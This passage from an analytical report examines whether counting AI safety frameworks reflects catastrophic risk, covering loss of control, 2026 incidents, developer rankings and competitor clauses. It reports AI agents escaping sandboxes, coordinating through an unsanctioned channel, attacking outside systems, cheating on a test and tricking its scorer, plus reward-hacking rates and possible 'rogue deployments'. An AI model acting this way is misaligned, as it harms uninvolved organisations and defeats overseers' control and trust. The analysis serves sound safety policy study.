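Suppose ten developers have 10 million users each, and one user in 100,000 is seriously harmed every year. That is 100 people per developer and 1,000 in total. If nine developers adopt precautions that cut the rate tenfold, the total falls to 190. The careless developer then causes more than half of the remaining harm, but the others' precautions have prevented 81% of the original total. Premise 2 is false here, because each adopter lowers the total by the amount of harm it prevents among its own users.

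A count of adopters can still mislead if the companies differ in size. Suppose the careless developer has 60 million of the 100 million users. Adoption by the other nine lowers the total only from 1,000 to 640. A company with a popular but mediocre chatbot may matter more for accidents than a frontier developer with few customers, so for this kind of harm it is better to weight companies by number of users than by capability.

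Most accidents of this kind also fail premise 1, since they harm people one at a time. One developer could cause a catastrophic accident if many essential services relied on its model and the model failed in all of them at once. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that shared models and infrastructure can make failures correlated. Even a fairly careful developer could become a single point of failure, because the damage depends on how many hospitals, banks or power companies use its model. Precautions at rival companies would help only the institutions that used those companies' models instead.

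### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it. A single developer could in principle cause a catastrophe this way, because a system that escapes can act far outside the company that built it and harm people who never used it. Premise 1 is therefore plausible if the system is capable enough.

Premise 2 is weaker. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second model with the same chance roughly doubles the risk, to 1.99% if the two fail independently. If one developer then cuts its model's chance to 0.1%, the total falls by nearly half, to 1.1%, even though the other model's chance is still 1%. Every adopter lowers the risk, as with accidents, and doesn't displace it, because a system that a careful developer has contained doesn't move to a careless one.

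Adoption may reduce risk even more than calculated here. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. Two escaped models could then pose more than the sum of their separate risks, so a developer that contains its own model may also make the others less dangerous.

The argument from the least-constrained developer is stronger if loss of control comes mainly from a technical problem that no developer has solved. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that his company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. He also put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If he is right about the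 technical problem, a framework lowers the danger from superintelligence only if it leads a company to stop or delay, and the danger remains as long as another company continues. One developer that continues may then be almost as dangerous as ten. This is the strong form of premise 2, but it depends on systems that don't exist yet and assumes that restraint by some developers doesn't give anyone enough time to solve the problem.

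Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most specific public claim in support of premise 1. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into another company's computers, reaching dozens of servers and gaining full control of one. In a September essay, Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would exceed even the threshold Saeri and colleagues used. The claim is a forecast, and Amodei made it while arguing for slower development across the industry.

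### The agent incidents of 2026

That attack was the best documented of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation. These incidents are some of the first direct evidence of what failures at frontier developers look like and whether companies with published safety frameworks avoid them.

In July, several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test environment was meant to have no internet access, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models got past the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents, each in a separate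 sandbox, communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Within four hours they had found a universal way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the results.

The details are unusually reliable because outsiders checked them. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the investigators later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one before something worse.

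On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. In late September, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to government health systems (Ghoshal, *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*, 2026).

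OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models reached outside systems during tests run by the Israeli firm Irregular. The evidence about Google is thinner. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit with Gemini agents, but gives few details.

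None of these incidents was a catastrophe by the definitions above. They do support part of premise 1, because a failure inside one company harmed organisations that had no part in its tests. They also support the modest reading of premise 2, because good precautions at Google or Anthropic would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Other parties' defences sometimes helped. When an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, though by then it had run on 15 real systems. But the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

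All four companies had published safety frameworks before these incidents, and all four appear in METR's count of twelve companies and in the GovAI brief's count of thirteen, which adds Shanghai AI Lab. A developer can therefore count as an adopter and still lack adequate precautions when they are needed, so the danger doesn't come only from companies outside the count.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would likewise have blocked what its own agents did. Both companies had relaxed those protections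 to measure what the models could do. Safety frameworks commit companies to such tests, so adopting one can create new opportunities for an accident unless the company also secures its test environments.

The companies' precautions weren't fully independent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had trouble in environments run by the same contractor, Irregular, although the Hugging Face attack was separate. Counting policies treats the three companies' frameworks as separate safeguards, but one contractor's mistake could weaken all of them. Better checks at Irregular might have prevented failures at all three companies without raising the count.

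Even within one company, a policy doesn't guarantee uniform behaviour. Each of Anthropic's first three incidents involved a different model. The oldest recognised that it had reached a real system and continued its attack. Another correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it wasn't. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases, and considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That distinction affects which precautions would help, but either kind of failure can start at a company that has a framework.

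If adopters still carry substantial risk, the number of published frameworks is a poor guide to safety, as the argument concludes, but the risk comes as much from adopters as from other developers. Real improvements at the adopting companies could therefore lower the total risk considerably, which counts against the claim that only the least-constrained developer matters. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) supports this objection. It summarises an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without humans knowing.

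The four companies may appear in the record because they disclose more and run more capable agents, not because they are more careless. A company that never looked for incidents would have had none to report. The full assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was possible only because all four agreed to take part. In September OpenAI published six more incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Anthropic began the review that uncovered its first three incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

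More capable agents can also cause more kinds of incidents. An agent that can't find a security flaw can't escape through one, however careless its developer is. Comparing developers fairly would require the number of incidents per test for agents of similar ability, but few such figures exist. Anthropic's incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Outsiders can't calculate an equivalent figure for a company that publishes no reviews. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that British government researchers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on real external systems by Anthropic and OpenAI agents. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, but this doesn't show that Anthropic is the more careless company, because the researchers were testing particular models under permissive conditions.

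According to the Hindustan Times, in December 2025 researchers working on ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, saw it attempt unauthorised cryptocurrency mining and open hidden connections to outside machines. Alibaba is on neither METR's nor GovAI's list of companies with frameworks. A security company, NewCore, reported that two agents from xAI, which has a framework, made 31 unsuccessful attempts in five days to reach its employees' accounts. These cases are too few to show whether companies with frameworks have more or fewer failures than companies without them.

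Incident totals are also inconclusive. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The rise could reflect more failures, more use of agents or more reporting. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, so the true number may be far higher than the number reported publicly.

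CERT-In's advisory shows how much the public record of AI intrusions depends on voluntary disclosure. Several AI companies told the agency that, during research and testing, their models had reached live systems at Indian organisations and read business records that included personal data. None of the organisations had detected the intrusion. If a developer didn't review its logs, or kept the results to itself, the public might never learn of a similar intrusion, and the developer would look safer than those that reported theirs.

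## How to tell which frontier developer is least constrained

Testing premise 3 of the argument, that the least-constrained developer has a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe, requires first identifying that developer. Observers can rank developers by what the law requires of them, what they have promised, or what they do, and these rankings often disagree. For example, a company may have weak safeguards in a place with strict laws, or careful engineers but no legal duties.

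The least-constrained developer is the one with the weakest precautions actually in force, so identifying it depends on what developers do in practice. Outsiders can see laws and promises much more easily, though, and these also help predict how long good practice will last. A company can drop voluntary precautions overnight, but it risks a penalty if it drops those required by law.

The developer must also be near the frontier. A company with no safeguards poses little catastrophic risk if its best model can't give expert help with a weapon or carry out a long cyberattack. Two common guides to capability are the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, and the Intelligence Index, from the company Artificial Analysis. Each combines results from many tests into one score.

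To decide which developers are within a few months of the frontier, we have to convert score gaps into time. If a developer's best model scores d points below the world's best, and the best score rises by r points a year, the developer trails by roughly d/r years. For example, if the best score rises by 15 points a year, a developer five points behind trails by about four months and is still near the frontier, while one 15 points behind trails by a year.

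Zvi's November 2026 newsletter, *AI #195*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level on Epoch's index and three points apart on Artificial Analysis's, so both companies clearly meet the condition. But general scores are only a rough guide to danger, since a model with a middling score may be unusually good at hacking or biology.

### What the law requires

Most laws on frontier AI apply to a whole class of developers, so they can't show which company in that class is less constrained. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires more of a careless company than of a careful one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares SB 53 with rules elsewhere. Developers in California must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and fines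 go up to $1 million. The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours for reports but will fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of models that pose a systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and those that don't sign it must show equivalent compliance another way. Under the Code, developers set out a safety framework before putting a model on the market. The framework defines tiers of risk by what models can do, and at least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has.

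A Chinese developer may face more official checks than an American one and still have fewer duties that concern catastrophe. Since August 2023, China has required companies whose public AI services could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, whereas the Californian and New York laws rely mainly on transparency. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's measures mostly target harmful content and security problems. The national standard for the security assessments covers 31 kinds of risk, in areas such as content safety, discrimination and fair commercial dealing. A separate official framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

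### What companies have promised

Frontier developers made their broadest promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and four more joined later, the last in February 2025 according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and publish a framework for what they would do if a model approached those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

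By late 2025, eight of the twenty had not published such a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). According to METR, the other five were Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, found that two of the eight, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had no framework. The other six are not among the nine leading companies that the institute grades, so most of the broken promises were made by companies that matter less for catastrophic risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the institute also grades, never signed at Seoul.

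In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, partly through red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, so a count of Seoul signatures alone would leave out the pledges it made in China.

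The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) rated how far companies had implemented their frameworks, based partly on the companies' own survey answers. It rated Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks "substantially implemented" and OpenAI's in progress. The extent of Google DeepMind's and Meta's implementation was unclear. These ratings put xAI ahead of OpenAI, yet eight months later the institute's reviewers gave xAI an F.

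The most recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The one-page text calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems
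- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reviewers' reports

The accord has no legal force, although it allows that its measures may become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

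Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. None of the European or Chinese companies in the institute's index signed either. All six signatories were already among the twelve companies that METR credits with a safety framework, so the accord added no new developer. If the signatories carry it out, outside audits could still improve their precautions considerably. But the accord doesn't help identify the least-constrained American developer, because Anthropic and xAI made the same promise.

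### What outsiders can see of practice

An earlier White House agreement shows how hard it is to check whether companies do what they promise. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company's rewards for reporting security flaws cover its AI systems. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence that it had kept its promise, and a 0 otherwise.

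The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the highest scores, all at least 60%: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on the security of their model weights, with an average score of 17%. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. This commitment is especially relevant to catastrophe because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. But a zero doesn't prove that security was poor. The companies hadn't promised to publish these details and may have wanted to hide them from attackers, and some of the eleven largely don't develop models.

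The White House commitments didn't apply to every signatory in the same way. For the first seven companies, they covered only models more powerful than any then released. When eight more joined in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers never signed, so the scores can't show whether one of them is the least constrained.

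The Future of Life Institute's index does include them. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0. The table shows the results beside the promises.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Seoul commitments | White House accord of 2026 |
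|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Signed, framework published | Signed by Google |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Signed, no framework | Not signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | Not signed | Not signed |
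| xAI | F | 0.65 | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Not signed | Not signed |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Signed, no framework | Not signed |

The companies' grades match their promises fairly well, except for xAI, which made the same promises as the four highest-ranked companies but scored below two Chinese companies that hadn't published a framework.

### How far to trust the grades

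Small differences in this table mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D− by 0.05. If one of the seven reviewers had graded Mistral a full letter higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.14 points, which is the size of the gap between Mistral and DeepSeek. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI is too large for one reviewer to have produced.

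The index also depends heavily on disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and the reviewers relied on public material and a survey of the companies for the others. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They also have the four lowest scores. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, or companies that don't answer may get less credit for the precautions they take. Not answering probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, though, because Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 points more than Alibaba.

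A missing document is weak evidence that a particular company is worse than its rivals, because missing information is common throughout the industry. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public documentation of 30 widely used AI agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety entries. They sent their notes to the companies for correction but received substantive comments from only four of the 30.

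The overall grades mix catastrophic risks with everyday harms, and this changes the order near the bottom. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C− and xAI received an F. In the domains closest to catastrophe, xAI matched or slightly outscored both Chinese companies. It received a D− on risk assessment, where they each received an F, and a D on safety frameworks, where they each received a D−. All three failed on existential safety, which concerns plans to keep control of much more capable AI.

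The reviewers' opinions may also affect the grades. Axios points out that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about AI risk. Strict reviewers would lower every company's grade, but that alone wouldn't change the ranking. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose business customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable defence where the customer is a bank or a hospital, but a person who wants to misuse a model has no reason to add any controls.

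The grades were also a poor predictor of which companies would have incidents. OpenAI received the best rating for risk assessment, and in July, the month after the evidence cut-off, its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that tests and discloses more may have more incidents on record.

### Tests that don't rely on disclosure

Outside researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing the models themselves. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and estimated what it would cost an attacker to do so reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break. Google did badly despite ranking third in the Future of Life Institute's index.

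xAI and Google also got some poor results in later tests by the company Gray Swan. One benchmark uses 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

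But one bad model doesn't show how careful its developer is. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon only 8.0% on the same benchmark. Other Google models were the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. Such instructions succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the best result reported. Google looks less careful than xAI if judged by its worst model, but its best models beat everyone else's on some tests.

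Results on misuse bear more directly on catastrophe. A single attempt to get past the safeguards on biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. But even these tests leave out much of what makes a developer careful, including whether it protects its model weights, secures its own test environments and would hold back a model that proved too dangerous.

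### Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek

The three companies with failing grades differ in the laws they face, the promises they have made and how close they are to the frontier.

Mistral is based in the EU, so it is subject to the most extensive binding law on frontier models, yet it received the lowest score. The index's evidence ends in June 2026, when European and American compliance deadlines were still ahead, so the grade may miss precautions that the law later forced Mistral to take. But Mistral promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit and hadn't published one two years later. The Future of Life Institute also says that Mistral's leaders play down the risks from frontier AI and that its models do poorly on safety benchmarks.

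DeepSeek is the hardest to judge from outside. It has to pass government assessments before it releases a public service, and it has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. In 2025, the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also tested fifteen code-generating models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and rated two as high risk. An index built on public disclosure could easily overlook such work. In their notes on all three Chinese companies, the institute's reviewers wrote that the ratings largely reflect the country's rules. But Z.ai and Alibaba face the same rules and scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek, so the law can't explain DeepSeek's lower grade.

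The case against xAI is more direct. Its framework sets thresholds but, according to the institute, has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so a company could follow it fully and still release a dangerous model. The institute also found no sign of a meaningful safety team, and no data on tests of whether xAI's models can automate AI research. FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's results also support the case against xAI, and they don't depend on what xAI chose to disclose.

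Capability also strengthens the case that xAI is the least-constrained frontier developer. FAR.AI treated xAI's Grok 4.5 as one of four leading models in July 2026 and included none from Mistral or DeepSeek. One organisation's selection is much weaker evidence than an index score, but it suggests that xAI is closer to the frontier than the other two. If Mistral and DeepSeek trail by more than a few months, neither can be the least-constrained frontier developer, however weak its precautions. Their models might still be capable enough for some kinds of attack.

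### How long a name stays right

Based on evidence from 2026, xAI is the most likely candidate for least-constrained frontier developer, but the case is only moderately strong. Its poor grades agree with the results of two separate groups of testers, and it has a stronger claim to be near the frontier than Mistral or DeepSeek. But xAI didn't answer the survey, Google did about as badly in some of the tests, and outsiders can't compare how the companies secure their weights or supervise agents in-house. A safer conclusion is that xAI is less constrained than Anthropic or OpenAI.

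Developers' safety rankings also change quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, ranked xAI fourth, at the head of a second tier that also included Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Seven months later, xAI had dropped to seventh and Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C+ to a C, and DeepSeek's from a D to an F. Even the top-ranked companies had loosened earlier pledges to pause development, in some cases by adding conditions that depend on their competitors.

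The index's twice-yearly grades may describe models that a company has already replaced. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in July, and by the end of the year Gray Swan was testing Grok 4.7. A new model can have better safeguards, or it can bring a careless developer within a few months of the frontier while the developer's precautions stay the same. Anyone who relies on knowing which developer is least constrained therefore needs to check again after each major release.

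## Safety policies that loosen when a competitor is laxer

Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds with weaker ones. The number of adopters stays the same when a company uses the clause. Williams and colleagues found reasoning of this kind in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The first four companies also have the best safety grades.

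The argument for loosening is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what the world already faces. If a rival's model already gives dangerous help to anyone who asks, a second such model may add little risk, though this is more plausible for misuse than for accidents or loss of control.

### What would let each company relax

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. OpenAI added it to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025; the first version, from 2023, had no such passage. As Williams and colleagues quote it, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of capability if another developer's model reaches one of OpenAI's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards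 stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the clause may not last.

Google DeepMind treats rival models as one factor in its ordinary decisions about risk. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026), the company can conclude that a release adds little risk of misuse if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. It can also accept less security for a model's weights than it recommends, provided the security at least matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not have to announce when such a comparison influenced a decision.

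For models that could automate AI research or undermine human control, Google DeepMind's list of factors includes rivals' safeguards only for the security of weights. That limit is sensible, since one company's uncontrollable model doesn't make another's any safer. Under the framework's second version, from February 2025, whether the company adopted its own protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that line in September 2025, but it still writes that its security recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

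Meta's policy has changed the most since the GovAI survey. Its first framework, from February 2025, put a model in the highest risk class only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be in the highest class, because the scenario could occur with the other one. In April 2026, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*. It sets the threshold at whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, so a model can meet it even if a rival's model is equally capable. Meta still compares each model with a group of similar ones, including other companies', to anticipate risks and decide which safeguards might work.

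According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies compare their security with that of open-weight models, but does not make clear whether they may do so for safeguards against misuse or accidents.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The company widened the exception in October 2024, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the wider form. This allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of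 risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this exception by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, which is stricter. For example, for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones. It recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably stop even well-funded, well-staffed attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its own work but declines to commit to following them unilaterally.

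The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps this separation. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. If no competitor will soon have a comparable model, Anthropic will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
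- All close competitors are careful. If there is strong evidence of this, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
- One competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two commitments cover only "highly capable" models. Anthropic will use that label once its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July it clarified that the second test requires the overall pace to increase, so AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not meet it.

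None of the three covers a careless rival that is close behind, which is the case that matters most here. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations too, and revised the policy in April 2026 to make this clear. But a promise to consider a pause is weaker than a promise to delay until a model is safe.

The rewrite also reversed the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's strict safeguards applied unless it concluded that a rival was dangerously lax. Under the new policy, its promise to delay applies only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in. That uncertainty now leaves it free to proceed, whereas the 2025 policy would have kept the stricter commitment in force.

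In exchange, Anthropic now promises to disclose more, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it concludes that the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

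The table compares the four companies' terms.

| Company and version | What matters about rivals | What it can affect | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model reaches High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Required safeguards for that capability, which must stay stronger than the rival's | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
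| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similar public models have weaker safeguards or security | Safeguards against misuse, and security of model weights | Nothing specific to the comparison, though it aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta, April 2026 | Capabilities and test results of similar models | Estimates of risk and the choice of safeguards | Results for the similar models, and reasons for the release |
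| Anthropic, July 2026 | Rivals are far behind, or all close rivals are careful | Whether Anthropic must delay a highly capable model | The comparison and its role, if Anthropic relies on it while industry-wide risk is high |

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, but the public faces the combined risk from all developers' models. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic writes that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare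 for. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers.

This argument is that a pause by a careful developer would achieve little, and would also do harm because the company would lose influence over a technology that others keep developing. The second claim is harder to test because it depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier doing more to make other companies careful than to make them hurry. A less careful company that believed the same about itself could make the same argument.

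Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's competitor clause in the week it appeared, well before Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment in February 2026. The publication Transformer headlined its article on Anthropic's change "The end of voluntary pauses".

Williams and colleagues make the most detailed objections, though they wrote before Anthropic's rewrite. To use a clause properly, a company must show that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies find it hard to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because they may be secret and different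 techniques may work equally well. Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to underestimate how careful its rivals are.

They add that other industries rarely justify weaker safety measures by pointing to a laxer competitor. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. There are partial precedents, such as a European transport rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, but a competitor clause uses a careless rival as the benchmark instead.

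The law might not accept the excuse either. In an example from the same brief, a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could claim that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that had recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and then weakened it would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

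These objections apply most directly to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, under which a rival's laxer standards can justify lowering their own. Anthropic can reply that it now promises only what it expects to deliver, and that a modest promise it keeps is better than a strict one with an escape clause. That is a fair point about honesty, but it also means the adoption count includes a company whose strictest standards are recommendations.

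### Two ways standards could fall

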